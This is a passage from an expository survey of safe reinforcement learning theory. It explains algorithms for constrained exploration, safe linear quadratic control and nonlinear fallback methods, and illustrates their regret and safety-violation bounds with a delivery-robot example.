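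The loss from an exploratory action is the expected reward the learner gives up by taking that action once and then returning to the baseline. The losses in an episode must total at most η. Actions that look better than the baseline do not offset earlier losses.

The robot follows UCB-VI, the optimistic algorithm described at the start, until its pessimistic estimate of the total loss exceeds η/2. It then switches to the baseline for the rest of the trip. Suppose η is 1 and each exploratory action loses 0.2. After three such actions the total is 0.6, which exceeds the threshold of 0.5, so the robot switches.

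If the robot started exploring at the depot on every trip, it would always stop exploring before it reached the far side of town. It would never learn about the streets there, and its regret could grow linearly. Xu and colleagues therefore record the state where the robot stopped exploring. If it stopped at the market square, it follows the baseline on the next trip until it reaches the square, then resumes exploring. If it misses the square, it tries again on the following trip.

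Once the exploratory pieces add up to H steps, the algorithm joins them into one artificial episode. Each piece starts in the state where the previous one stopped, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. The joined episode is therefore statistically equivalent to one in which UCB-VI ran without interruption, so the usual analysis of UCB-VI applies.

The method's regret still grows like √K under two assumptions. The first is that every policy gets from any state to any other within H/2 steps on average. Otherwise the robot might never return to the place where it stopped. The second is that no single exploratory action loses more than η/2, so one step cannot take the total from below η/2 to above η. These assumptions rule out one-way bridges and actions that can sink the robot.

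The number of trips per artificial episode also has to stay small. As the learner improves, its exploratory actions lose less compared with the baseline, so it exhausts its allowance less often. Eventually most artificial episodes take a single trip.

Xu and colleagues say their safety rule adds only a constant factor to the regret, because the factor does not grow with the number of episodes, but the constant in their bound is large. The regret added by the rule is about 68H²√S/η times the main term for UCB-VI, divided by the square root of a logarithm. With S = 100 states, H = 10 steps, η = 1 and a million episodes, the factor is around 10,000. Halving the allowance η doubles it.

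The method did much better in simulations than this bound suggests. In a model of sepsis treatment based on hospital records, its regret levelled off at a similar rate to UCB-VI's, and it broke the limit for far fewer patients. Xu and colleagues also adapted it to a simulation of HIV treatment with continuous states, where the guarantee does not apply. The best treatment policies it found scored between 3.72 and 3.84 million, depending on the allowance. Ordinary exploration reached 3.82 million, and a learner that always stayed conservative reached 3.75 million.

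## Hard limits at every step of a Markov decision process

When every step must be safe, the robot has to look ahead, because a harmless turn may lead into a street with no safe way out. Uncertainty about a street on the far side of town can therefore rule out a turn at the depot, whereas in a bandit problem, uncertainty about an action's safety rules out only actions that are similarly uncertain.

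### Certifying a trip from its last step backwards

*A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) presents LSVI-NEW, an algorithm that avoids such traps while it learns. In the paper's model, a move consists of a state, an action and the state that follows. Each move has a safety cost between 0 and 1, which must never exceed a fixed limit. The learner measures these costs with random error. Costs and transition probabilities are unknown linear functions of d known features of the move.

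The learner starts with a known safe subgraph, which is a set of states and actions in which every possible move is within the limit and leads to another state in the set. For the robot, this could be a familiar route and every place it might end up after a skid. The learner also knows the cost of one move at each step of this route.

Before each trip, LSVI-NEW works out which actions it can certify, starting with the last step and moving backwards. An action has to meet two conditions:

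- the worst plausible cost of every move it could cause is within the limit;
- every state it could lead to has at least one certified action at the next step.

Suppose the limit is 0.8 and the robot can turn from the market into an alley at a cost of 0.3. Every exit from the alley has a worst plausible cost of 0.85. The algorithm rejects the exits first, then the alley, and then the turn, although the turn's own cost is well within the limit. It would reject the turn even if the robot had only a 1% chance of ending up in the alley.

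As in linear bandits, the best safe policy may include actions that the learner cannot yet certify as safe. LC-LUCB makes up for this by adding a bonus to the plausible reward of uncertain actions, and LSVI-NEW needs three such bonuses.

The first is for uncertainty about the costs of the moves an action could lead to, and the second is for uncertainty about later steps. Even if the exact cost of the turn into the alley is known, uncertainty about the exits can keep the robot from taking it, so the algorithm has to encourage the robot towards states from which it can learn more.

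The third bonus is for uncertainty at the first step of the trip. If the robot goes north from the depot because of this uncertainty, when the best safe policy goes south, the robot and that policy are in different states from then on. Standard proofs compare the learner's estimates with the true values in each state, but here the learner may never visit the states on the best route. The third bonus makes up for the difference between the states the robot reaches and those the best safe policy would have reached.

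The proof requires two further assumptions. The features of the available actions must form a star-convex set around those of the known safe action, so that the learner can approach an untested action gradually. Similar actions must also earn similar rewards and lead to similar actions later. Otherwise, a robot could lose most of its later reward by turning one street too early, even though the features of that turn were nearly right.

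### How the known route limits learning

With high probability, LSVI-NEW keeps every step within the limit. Its regret over K episodes of H steps is of order

dH³√(dK)/Δ,

up to logarithms. The safety parameter Δ measures how much room the known route leaves for exploration. It equals the limit, minus the highest known cost on the route, minus an allowance for how much the cost can vary between possible results of the same action. If the limit is 0.8, the highest known cost is 0.5 and the allowance is 0.2, then Δ is 0.1. An unpredictable environment therefore leaves less room, even if the known route is safe.

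The rate matches the best one Shi and colleagues cite for problems where actions can be unsafe but every state has a safe way to continue. Without a safety rule, regret for this kind of model is of order dH²√K. For d = 5, H = 10 and Δ = 0.1, the bound with the safety rule is about 220 times as high, but both grow with the square root of K.

For any safe algorithm, there is also a problem on which regret is at least of order

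max(dH√K, H/Δ²).

Ignoring constants, with d = 5, H = 10 and K = 10,000, the first term is 5,000. The second is 1,000 if Δ is 0.1, so the ordinary difficulty of learning dominates. If Δ is 0.01, the second term is 100,000, the most reward any policy could earn in 10,000 episodes. However, the theorem divides this term by 24 and applies only when K is at least 32 times the resulting bound. For Δ = 0.01, it therefore guarantees a regret of about 4,200, and only for runs of at least 133,000 episodes.

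The second term comes from two environments that differ in whether the cost of one attractive first action is Δ above or Δ below the limit. The learner needs on the order of 1/Δ² noisy measurements to tell them apart, and until then it may lose a fixed share of the H units of reward in each episode.

As with LC-LUCB, a small safety parameter multiplies the growing part of the upper bound but not that of the lower bound. The upper bound is also very loose for short runs. With d = 5, H = 10 and Δ = 0.1, it falls below the largest possible regret only after about 125 million episodes, even ignoring constants and logarithms.

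### Why the learner must know what can happen next

To check the second condition for certifying an action, LSVI-NEW needs a complete list of the states the action could lead to, but not their probabilities. Shi and colleagues argue that without this list, no safe algorithm can have regret that grows more slowly than the number of steps.

Suppose the robot's list for a bridge includes the canal, although nothing can push the robot off the bridge. The algorithm blocks the bridge, so the robot never collects the data that would correct the list, and regret grows linearly if the best safe policy crosses it. If the list leaves out the canal but the robot can fall in, the algorithm may certify the bridge, and the robot will eventually break the limit.

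Data from other robots could not prove that a crossing is safe either. After 1,000 crossings without a fall, the chance of a fall could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. A rule that forbids every unsafe move requires a chance of exactly zero, which no finite number of crossings can establish. The list of unsafe moves has to come from another source, such as a map or the physics of the bridge. If engineers list too many moves as a precaution, the robot has a permanent conservatism gap, as it does with a coarse model.

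### Learning the traps by falling into them

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) assumes much less, only that some safe policy exists from the starting state. The learner is not given a safe action or a list of next states, so it will sometimes exceed the limit. Each state has a safety cost, and total violation adds up the excess over the limit at every step, with no credit for steps below the limit.

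Their algorithm, SUCBVI, also works backwards from the last step, but it starts by treating everything as safe. It uses the lowest plausible cost for each state and lists only the next states it has observed. When the robot first slides from the ramp into the canal, SUCBVI adds the canal to the ramp's list. Once it has enough evidence that the canal is unsafe, it avoids the ramp as long as another action still looks safe.

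If SUCBVI classifies every action as one that could lead to failure, it picks the action with the highest estimated reward, regardless of how likely each is to cause failure. This fits a definition of safety that counts any chance of failure as unsafe, but it is a poor choice for a robot that could still reduce the chance of failure from 50% to 1%.

With S states, A actions and T = HK steps in total, SUCBVI's regret is of order H√(SAT). Its total violation is of order

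√(ST) + S²AH².

The first term comes from errors in the estimated costs, and the second from unexpected next states. At most S²AH of these unexpected states can occur, one for each combination of state, action, next state and step, and each can cause violations throughout an episode of H steps. In the small town with 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps per trip, the second term allows for 16 million units of violation.

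If every unsafe state exceeds the limit by at least a fixed amount g, the first term becomes S/g and total violation grows with T only through logarithmic factors, though the 16 million remains. In simulations, SUCBVI's reward approached that of the best safe policy, while methods designed for expected-cost budgets settled on policies that kept violations low only on average.

Xiong and colleagues also adapt the method to a learner that explores before it is given a reward. For any reward it later receives, the learner must return a policy that is within ε of the best safe policy and has an expected violation of at most ε. The safety requirement adds a term to the sample complexity that grows like 1/ε, while the main term grows like 1/ε². For the small town with ε = 0.1, the extra term is 2.5% of the main one. As with relaxed feasibility under a budget, the safety requirement adds relatively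 few samples when the final policy is allowed a small tolerance.

### Why low regret forces violations

No algorithm can improve on SUCBVI's violation rate without more knowledge. Xiong and colleagues prove that if an algorithm's expected regret is at most HK/24 on every problem, its expected violation is at least of order √(ST) on some problem. This result covers every algorithm with sublinear regret, once K is large enough, and some with linear regret.

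The proof uses a town with n districts, where the robot picks one and stays there for the rest of the trip. The first district is safe but earns nothing, and the others earn 1 per step. In one version of the town, all the others exceed the limit by a small amount e. In the second version, one of them is exactly at the limit and therefore safe. To have low regret in the second version, the robot has to look for that district, which means visiting unsafe ones.

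The robot needs about 1/e² steps to recognise an excess of e, so checking 100 districts takes about 100/e² steps. Suppose it has a million steps in total:

| Excess e | Steps needed to check all districts | Total violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 million | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 100 million | up to 1,000 |

A large excess is easy to detect, and a very small one adds little violation per step. Total violation is greatest for an excess in between, where it is √(nT) = 10,000. The proof has at least half as many districts as states, which gives the √(ST) rate.

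A second lower bound shows that the safety rule can make rewards harder to learn. Suppose an unsafe shortcut is clearly better than any other route. A robot with no safety rule soon finds the shortcut, so its regret grows slowly, but a robot that must follow the rule has to choose between safe routes that differ only slightly in reward. Xiong and colleagues construct problems of this kind where any algorithm whose violation grows slowly enough has regret of at least order √(HST), although an unconstrained learner could have much lower regret against its own benchmark.

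### What lets some algorithms avoid all violations

LSVI-NEW has sublinear regret and no violations, so it must use knowledge that the lower bound excludes. A known safe route and a list of next states are not enough to achieve this. The proof also applies to a robot that knows the streets and the safe district, because these are the same in both versions of the town. The robot learns nothing about the other districts while it stays in the safe one.

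LSVI-NEW avoids this problem because the costs of all moves depend on the same d coefficients, and because the robot can try small departures from its known route. It can then estimate the cost of a distant district before going there. Linear costs alone are not enough either, because a learner that knows no safe actions cannot be sure that its first measurement is safe. For such learners, Wei, Liu and Ying (2023) prove a lower bound on violation of order √(HK) in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*.

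LSVI-AE is designed to try actions early on even when they may exceed the limit. It scores each action by its optimistic reward minus a penalty for any estimated excess over the limit, then picks the action with the highest score. Being below the limit doesn't raise an action's score. The penalty weight is at least k − 1 in episode k, so by about the thousandth episode an estimated excess of 0.01 lowers the score by at least about 10 units of reward.

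With linear costs, LSVI-AE has regret of order √(d³H⁴K) and violation of order H√(dK). Wei and colleagues also allow smooth nonlinear costs, which the methods without violations do not allow. However, they assume that every state has some safe action, even though the learner does not know which one, so their analysis excludes streets with no safe way out.

### Actions separated by a gap

The possible actions do not always form a star-convex set. *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car merging into traffic. The car can drive slowly and let another car pass, or accelerate and merge first. Anything in between would cause a collision, so the car cannot shift gradually from one option to the other.

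Their learner knows a safe action in every state, so no state is a trap and it does not have to work backwards to find safe states. The difficulty is proving that its reward estimates are accurate. The learner uses the same data to estimate the value of later states and to predict which states will follow, so the proof must cover every value function the algorithm might compute. The proof uses a finite list of reference functions, chosen so that every possible value function is close to one of them. The list has to be short for the regret bound to be useful.

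A gap in the available speeds can make this list very long. Suppose the reward equals the speed, the safety cost is a coefficient times the speed, and the limit is 0.6. The car can drive at any speed up to 1/3 or between 2/3 and 1. If the coefficient is 0.90, the highest certified speed is 2/3. If it is 0.91, a speed of 2/3 has a safety cost of about 0.607, which is over the limit, so the highest certified speed drops to 1/3. Without the gap, it would drop only from 0.667 to 0.659. In the paper's version of this example, the drop happens at a different coefficient in each state, so the list must have at least as many entries as there are states.

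To solve this, the algorithm, NCS-LSVI, starts with a phase of pure exploration, in which it picks random actions whose features lie at a small distance r from those of the known safe action. If the known safe action has a cost of zero, each of these actions has a cost of at most r√d. The paper assumes that the safety limit τ is higher than r√d, so they are all safe. They also cover every direction in which the features can vary, so the learner can estimate costs on the far side of the gap without crossing it.

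By the end of this phase, the estimates are good enough to certify every action at least a chosen distance m inside the limit. Only actions closer to the limit can still enter or leave the certified set. For these, Roknilamouki and colleagues assume that the learner can scale the action back slightly towards the known safe one without meeting a gap in the available actions. The certified set then changes gradually, so the list of reference functions stays short.

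The exploration phase here is meant to stop small changes in the estimates from causing large changes in the value functions, whereas in Safe-LUCB it serves to bring the best action into the certified set. With high probability, regret is of order √(d³H⁴K)/τ, plus the loss from the first phase, and no step exceeds the limit.

With d = 5, r = 0.1 and m = 0.1, the theorem requires at least 8 million exploratory episodes in the first phase, and halving either distance makes the phase about four times as long. In a simulation of the merging car, 2,000 such episodes were enough for regret to grow sublinearly. The car never broke its lane-keeping limit, but a separate module prevented collisions, so the test did not involve learning to avoid them.

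Star-convex sets need no such phase, because their certified sets always change gradually. A 2021 proof by Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang treated the certified set as if it were fixed. Roknilamouki and colleagues correct this error, but their bound has an extra factor of √log(1/τ), which is only about 2 when the limit τ is 0.01.

### What a learner gains by accepting violations

The bounds so far describe the worst problem of a given size. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, from October 2026, shows that a learner that accepts some violations can do much better on easier problems. Its algorithm, SVAE, needs no known safe policy, no list of next states and no linear structure. Like SUCBVI, it starts by assuming that untested actions are safe. Its regret bound is the sum of three terms:

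- √(SAHKv), where v is the largest variance in total reward under any safe policy;
- S√(AH³ min(K, C)), where C measures how hard it is to recognise unsafe actions;
- S²AH², which does not grow with K.

The first term can also use v, the variance that the learner encounters, if that is lower. A safety rule can reduce v by removing unpredictable routes. Suppose rewards are fixed and a safe trip passes at most three points where chance decides the next state. If each chance event changes the later reward by at most 2, v is at most 3 × 2²/4 = 3. The worst case for 20 steps is 100, so the first term, which scales with the square root of v, is nearly six times smaller. If safe policies earn predictable rewards, v is zero and the first term disappears.

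C sums the difficulty of recognising each unsafe action that a safe policy could encounter. An action whose cost is 0.1 above the limit contributes 1/0.1² = 100. Suppose another action is harmless itself but has a 1% chance of leading to a square with two exits, both 0.1 above the limit. The difficulty of recognising both exits is 100 + 100 = 200, but the robot reaches the square only once in 100 attempts on average, so the action contributes 200/0.01 = 20,000.

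Once K exceeds C, the second term stops growing. On a fixed problem with v = 0, total regret therefore grows only like a power of log K. Some loss from recognising unsafe actions is unavoidable, however. The paper proves a lower bound of order

√(SAHKv) + √(SAH min(K, C)),

so even a town with perfectly predictable safe routes can be hard to learn. For the small town, the second term of SVAE's bound is 200 times the corresponding term here, which leaves room for a better algorithm or a stronger lower bound.

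SVAE explores less when observed rewards vary little, but does not apply this shortcut to safety costs. Suppose a street has a safety cost of 1 on 1% of trips and 0 on the rest. There is a 61% chance that the first 50 trips all have zero cost, and a narrow confidence interval based on those trips would be misleading.

The table compares the guarantees, leaving out logarithms. For SVAE, it gives the worst-case regret without the term that does not grow with K.

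| Algorithm | Safety knowledge at the start | Regret | Total violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSVI-NEW | Safe subgraph and all possible next states | dH³√(dK)/Δ | 0 |
| NCS-LSVI | A safe action in every state | √(d³H⁴K)/τ, plus the first phase | 0 |
| LSVI-AE | None, but every state has a safe action | √(d³H⁴K) | H√(dK) |
| SUCBVI | None, but a safe policy exists | √(H³SAK) | √(HSK) + S²AH² |
| SVAE | None, but a safe policy exists | S√(AH³K) | H√(SAK) + S²AH² |

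SVAE has a higher violation than SUCBVI because its costs depend on the action and the step as well as the state, so it has more to learn. If every unsafe cost exceeds the limit by at least g, SVAE's violation bound becomes SAH/g + S²AH², up to logarithms. With g = 0.1, the bound is about 16.1 million for the small town, and almost all of it comes from unexpected next states. This guarantee is useful only for a simulator or for harms that engineers can repair between trips.

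## Safe learning in continuous control

The learners in the last two sections return to a starting point after every trip. A robot holding its course in gusty wind is never reset, and its position and steering can take any value. Theorists study this problem with the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and input, plus a random disturbance.

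Suppose the robot drives along the towpath. Let x be its distance in centimetres from the middle of the path, u its steering correction and w the push from the wind. Its next position is

xₜ₊₁ = axₜ + buₜ + wₜ.

For a system with several positions, speeds and inputs, matrices A and B, unknown to the learner, replace the numbers a and b. Each step has a quadratic cost, here x² + 12u², which penalizes both drifting and steering. The robot must also stay within 50 cm of the middle at every step, and its steering may be similarly limited.

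Regret is the learner's total cost over T steps minus that of a benchmark controller designed with the true a and b. The usual benchmark is the best safe linear controller, u = −Kx, which always corrects the same share of the robot's drift. *Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees* (Li, Das and colleagues, 2021) explains that there is no efficient way to compute the best controller of any kind under such limits, even when the matrices are known. Without limits, the best possible regret grows as √T.

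### Why exploration uses up the safety margin

If the robot always steers by −Kx, its next position is (a − bK)x + w, so a − bK can be estimated from its data, but a and b can't be estimated separately. The usual remedy is to add small random steering movements, but these can push the robot towards the water just as gusts do.

Suppose a and b are both 1, and each gust pushes the robot up to 20 cm, with an average squared push of 100. If every gust blows the same way, the robot drifts up to 20 + 20(1 − K) + 20(1 − K)² + … = 20/K centimetres, so K must be at least 0.4 to keep it within 50 cm. The table shows how K rises as the controller allows for more. The costs leave out the direct effect of the random steering.

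| What the controller allows for | K | Average cost per step |
|---|---|---|
| No safety rule | 0.25 | 400 |
| Gusts | 0.4 | 456 |
| Gusts and random steering of up to 5 cm | 0.5 | 533 |
| The same, if b could be as low as 0.8 | 0.6 | 633 |

For linear controllers, the safety rule itself adds 56 to the control cost at each step. The other increases come from exploration and model error, and they shrink as the learner collects data.

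Losses from model error shrink more slowly under a safety rule than they would without one. Near K = 0.25, the cost curve is flat, so raising K by 0.01 adds only 0.35 to the cost, and raising it by 0.001 adds about a hundredth of that. At K = 0.4, the curve slopes upwards, so raising K by 0.01 adds 6.6, and raising it by 0.001 still adds 0.65. A model error of size r therefore adds a cost per step roughly proportional to r² when the safety limit doesn't matter, and to r when it does.

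### Exploring in bursts

Li and colleagues' algorithm runs in episodes, each twice as long as the last, and does not reset the system between them. Each episode starts with a short period of random inputs. The learner then updates its model and runs without random inputs until the next episode.

Each step's loss is proportional to the model error, so the trade-off is the same as for Safe-LUCB in linear bandits. Exploring for about T^(2/3) steps in total gives regret of order T^(2/3). If the learner instead added random inputs of size η at every step, the inputs would add about η to each step's loss and model error would add about 1/(η√T). The best choice, η = T^(−1/4), gives regret of order T^(3/4).

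Over a million steps, ignoring constants, T^(3/4) is about 32,000, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000. The last two correspond to average losses of 0.01 and 0.001 per step. At the T^(2/3) rate, the average loss would take a billion steps to fall to 0.001.

Li and colleagues find safe controllers efficiently by making the control input a weighted sum of recent disturbances, which the learner estimates from its model. The worst-case limits then become simple constraints on the weights. The learner tightens these constraints to allow for model error, random inputs and disturbances too old to be in the sum.

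The algorithm also needs a margin for changing controllers. A sudden switch between two controllers that are each safe on their own can break the limit, because the current state still reflects the old controller's inputs. The algorithm therefore finds an intermediate controller that is safe under both the old and the new constraints, moves to it in small steps, and then moves on to the new controller.

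The constraints are robust, meaning they must hold for every sequence of disturbances within a known bound. The state stays within its limits throughout the run with a chosen probability. The proof does not establish whether any algorithm can achieve better than T^(2/3) regret under these constraints.

### Information from enforcing the limit

*Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Schiffer and Janson, 2024) shows that enforcing a safety limit can provide "free exploration" in systems with one state and one input. The paper's rule limits the robot's expected position at the next step, before the wind acts. If gusts can move the robot by up to 20 cm, keeping its expected position within 30 cm of the middle keeps its real position within 50 cm of the middle.

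Suppose the robot steers by −0.25x. From 20 cm, it steers by −5 and lands at 15 cm on average. From 48 cm, it would steer by −12 and land at 36 cm on average, which is over the limit. A safety correction changes the steering to −18, which gives an average of 30 cm. The two average positions give the equations

- 20a − 5b = 15;
- 48a − 18b = 30.

The equations' only solution is a = b = 1. Without the correction, the second equation would be 48a − 12b = 36, which is a multiple of the first. The correction therefore supplies the information that random steering would otherwise have to provide.

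If gusts are strong enough to trigger corrections on a fixed share of steps, the model error after t steps is about 1/√t. Even if the loss at each step is proportional to this error, the total loss over T steps grows only as about √T. For weaker noise, the 2024 paper proves a regret bound of order T^(2/3).

In a sequel, Schiffer and Janson (2025) achieve √T regret for all noise levels. Their learner first explores for about √T steps, which reduces the model error to about T^(−1/4). Over a million steps, it would explore for about 1,000 steps and reduce the error to about 0.03.

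If the disturbances are strong relative to the limits, the learner relies on frequent corrections to improve its model. If they are weak, it uses the controller that would be best without a safety rule and corrects its actions when necessary. An error of 0.03 then adds about 0.03² to regret per step, or 1,000 in total. Corrections happen on at most about 3% of steps and add about 0.03 each, for another 1,000.

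### A stronger benchmark

The 2025 result also uses a more demanding benchmark, the best truncated linear controller. This controller steers by −Kx unless the expected next position would exceed the limit, in which case it steers just enough to keep the expected position at the limit.

On the towpath, a safe linear controller needs K = 0.4 everywhere, even in the middle. A truncated controller can use K = 0.25 and steer harder only when the robot is more than 40 cm from the middle. The robot is rarely that far out, so the truncated controller's average cost is close to 400, compared with 456 for the best safe linear controller. A learner that matched the best safe linear controller would have no regret against it, but its regret against the truncated controller would grow by about 56 per step.

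Truncated controllers are also useful when the limits are uneven, for example with water on one side and grass on the other, because a linear controller must treat both sides alike. If the disturbances have no upper bound, the only linear controller certain to meet the limit on the expected position is the one that steers the robot all the way back to the middle at every step, however much effort that takes.

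Truncated controllers are only one family, and Schiffer and Janson leave open whether a learner can match the best safe controller of any kind at either rate. It is also unclear whether their √T result extends to several dimensions, where a system may need several steps to return to its safe region.

### Planning with covariances

Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control...*, achieve √T regret in any number of dimensions, but with chance constraints instead of robust ones. A chance constraint requires each limit to hold with at least a chosen probability at every step. No controller can meet a robust constraint in their setting because the disturbances are Gaussian and so can be arbitrarily large.

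Suppose the robot must stay on the path with 99% probability at each step, counting only the side next to the canal. If its position is normally distributed around the middle, its standard deviation can be at most 50/2.33 = 21.5 cm, which is a variance of 462. With Gaussian gusts of standard deviation 10 cm, the controller with K = 0.25 has a position variance of 229, so it satisfies the rule. The rule then causes no loss of performance, but the robot still crosses the edge on about 470 of every million steps, compared with the 10,000 the rule allows.

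The algorithm plans with the covariance matrix of the state and input. For the towpath, this matrix contains the variance of the position (229), the variance of the steering (14.3) and the covariance between them (−57.1). These numbers give the average cost, 229 + 12 × 14.3 = 400, and the controller's gain, −57.1/229 = −0.25. The cost and the safety limit are both linear in the matrix, so a semidefinite program, a form of linear programming for matrices, can search efficiently for the best matrix.

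To choose a new controller, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. It estimates A and B from past data, leaving out the latest few steps.
2. It finds the covariance with the lowest cost that could plausibly be a steady state of the real system. This is the optimistic choice, because its cost is, with high probability, no higher than that of the best safe linear controller.
3. It constructs a pessimistic set of covariances that stay within the safety limit even after an allowance for model error.
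4. It mixes the optimistic covariance with that of a known safe controller, using as much of the optimistic one as the pessimistic set allows.

Suppose that, after the allowance for model error, the optimistic covariance has a position variance of 500 and the known safe one has 300. To keep the position variance within the limit of 462, the mixture can contain at most (462 − 300)/(500 − 300) = 81% of the optimistic covariance. This is the same idea as scaling back a dose in linear bandits, and the loss again shrinks as the model improves.

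The mixture describes a steady state, but the chance constraint also applies while the controller is changing. At each step, the algorithm therefore moves its target covariance only about 1/√T of the way towards the new mixture, or a thousandth of the way in a run of a million steps. Each change takes on the order of √T steps. The algorithm replans only when its data have become substantially more informative, so the number of changes grows like log T and the delays add about √T to the regret in total.

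Leaving out the latest data also helps with safety because it fixes the controller for the next few steps in advance. Given the earlier data, the state then stays normally distributed, so the variance calculation remains valid.

Nobody has yet shown whether √T regret is possible in several dimensions under robust constraints. Hutchinson and colleagues also leave open what happens under other kinds of disturbance, and whether a simpler algorithm that treats its estimated model as correct could reach the same rate.

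### What each learner must know

The table compares the three main results, leaving out logarithms and constants.

| Result | Safety rule at each step | Benchmark | Regret | Starting knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Robust constraints | Best safe linear controller | T^(2/3) | A small set of plausible matrices, a controller that stabilises all of them, and a bound on disturbances |
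| Schiffer and Janson (2025) | Limit on the expected next state, in one dimension | Best truncated linear controller | √T | Ranges for a and b, the distribution of disturbances, and a controller that stays slightly inside the limits |
| Hutchinson and colleagues | Chance constraints | Best linear controller under the same constraints | √T | A stable controller with slack, the covariance of disturbances, and a bound on the size of the matrices |

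Li and colleagues also assume that some linear controller keeps the system strictly inside the limits, and that the system starts close to its target. The initial uncertainty about the system must be small compared with the margin that controller leaves. If the uncertainty is too large, engineers have to collect more data with a known safe controller first.

### When safe experiments run out

In all three results, the system can keep producing useful data without permanently losing its safety margin. A robot that drifts towards the canal regains its margin when it returns to the middle. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) studies systems in which each experiment uses up part of a fixed margin.

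Suppose a learner runs a motor at a power u between 0 and 1 at each step and earns a reward of u. If the motor is worn, each step permanently uses up 0.1u² of a heat margin of 10. A healthy motor uses none. The learner doesn't know which kind it has. A sensor reads 0.1u on average if the motor is worn and 0 if it is healthy, with a random error of standard deviation 1.

Until the learner can rule out a worn motor, the squares of its power settings must add up to no more than 100. Over a million steps, it can earn at most 10,000 under this limit, compared with a million for a healthy motor at full power.

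Waiting for more evidence does not help, because the information from the sensor also depends on u². One measure of evidence is the average logarithm of how much better one explanation fits the data than another. Within the heat margin, the learner can collect at most 0.5 units of this evidence, however long it runs. It would need about 2 ln T = 27.6 units to use full power reliably on a healthy motor while keeping the chance of overheating a worn one below 1/T².

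Saligrama's bound implies that every learner this safe has regret of at least about 300,000 on the healthy motor. Regret grows in proportion to T, even though the learner always has a safe action. The same can happen in a linear system with quadratic cost. The √T rate is restored, up to logarithmic factors, if the learner can repeat a safe and informative experiment and return to the same state each time. In one of Saligrama's examples, hard braking is both safe and informative.

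### Nonlinear systems and a cautious fallback

Few robots have exactly linear dynamics, and Wendl and colleagues designed the SOOPER algorithm for systems whose dynamics are nonlinear and unknown. It starts with a cautious "prior policy" from a simulator or old data and uses it as a fallback. The safety rule requires the expected cost of each episode to stay within a budget.

Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the prior policy. If the total is below the budget, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the prior policy chooses what to do. Ignoring the discount on later costs, suppose the budget is 10 and the robot has already used 4. An action with an estimated further cost of 5 is allowed, but one with an estimated further cost of 7 is not.

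SOOPER computes the pessimistic estimate using a learned model and an estimate of that model's uncertainty. Each simulated step adds a penalty proportional to this uncertainty, so SOOPER treats actions in unfamiliar states as riskier. As it collects more data, the penalty shrinks and SOOPER uses the prior policy less often.

SOOPER trains its main policy on simulated episodes in the same model. A simulated episode ends when the cost estimate reaches the budget. The agent then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the prior policy would earn from there. The agent therefore learns to avoid the fallback only where doing so earns more reward. Ending episodes this way also removes the budget constraint from the training problem, so standard learning algorithms can solve it.

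The agent also earns a bonus for visiting places where the model is uncertain. The bonus encourages it to collect data that could make more policies provably safe, even where the model predicts little reward. Some earlier methods first explored to expand the safe set, ignoring reward, and then began the task.

Over N episodes, the regret is of order

Γ^(7/2) √N,

where Γ measures how much the learner could still find out about the dynamics. Γ itself grows with N, slowly for very smooth systems and faster for rough ones. The bound grows more slowly than N only if Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7). Even Γ = 10 multiplies √N by about 3,200, so the bound says little about short runs.

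The proof assumes that disturbances are Gaussian, that the dynamics are smooth, with known limits on how complex they are and how quickly they can change, and that the system resets between episodes. It also assumes that, from every state, the prior policy's expected cost is no higher than that of the best safe policy, which is a stronger requirement than staying within the budget from the starting state.

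Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those used to train the prior policy. They compared it with Wagener and colleagues' intervention method and two standard methods for keeping expected cost within a budget, all starting from the same prior policy. SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training on every task, and its final reward matched or exceeded that of every other method that stayed within the budget. In a version of the cart-pole swing-up task with only camera images as input, SOOPER also stayed within the budget and came close to the best reward.

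The team then trained a remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. The prior policy came from a simulator, and the controller had to act 60 times a second despite delays in its sensors and motors. Across five training runs, SOOPER satisfied its safety constraint and roughly doubled the prior policy's reward.

These tests measured uncertainty by how much the predictions of a group of neural networks disagreed. The proof requires an uncertainty measure that reliably covers the true dynamics, which neural networks do not guarantee. The safety results on the car are therefore experimental evidence, and the theorem does not apply to them.

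## Irreversible mistakes when no safe policy is known

Suppose the robot makes one endless trip, with no resets, and earns 0.5 a day on the main road. A tunnel leads off the road, and the robot could be in either of two towns that look the same until it enters the tunnel. In the first town, the tunnel opens onto a rich district where the robot earns 1 a day from the day it enters. In the second, the tunnel floods behind the robot, and the robot never earns anything again.

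The robot's observations on the road are identical in both towns, so its chance of entering the tunnel on any given day is also identical. Over 1,000 days, the best policy earns 1,000 in the first town and 500 in the second. If the robot enters on day t, its regret is

- 0.5 × (t − 1) in the first town, because it waited;
- 0.5 × (1,001 − t) in the second, because it is trapped.

These add up to 500 for every t. If the robot never enters, it loses 500 in the first town and nothing in the second, which also adds up to 500. Every learner, including one that chooses at random, therefore has an expected regret of at least 250 in one of the towns, and this bound grows in proportion to the number of days.

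Safety conflicts with low regret in the same way. A robot with at most a 1% chance of entering the tunnel has an expected regret of at least 495 in the first town. To keep its expected regret there below 50, it must enter with a probability above 90%, and it would then get trapped in the second town with the same probability. Spending longer on the road does not help, because the robot learns nothing about the tunnel there.

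*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a similar pair of environments and defines a trap as a state after which regret must grow linearly. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* gives an early version of the argument, in which the agent's first action sends it to heaven or hell.

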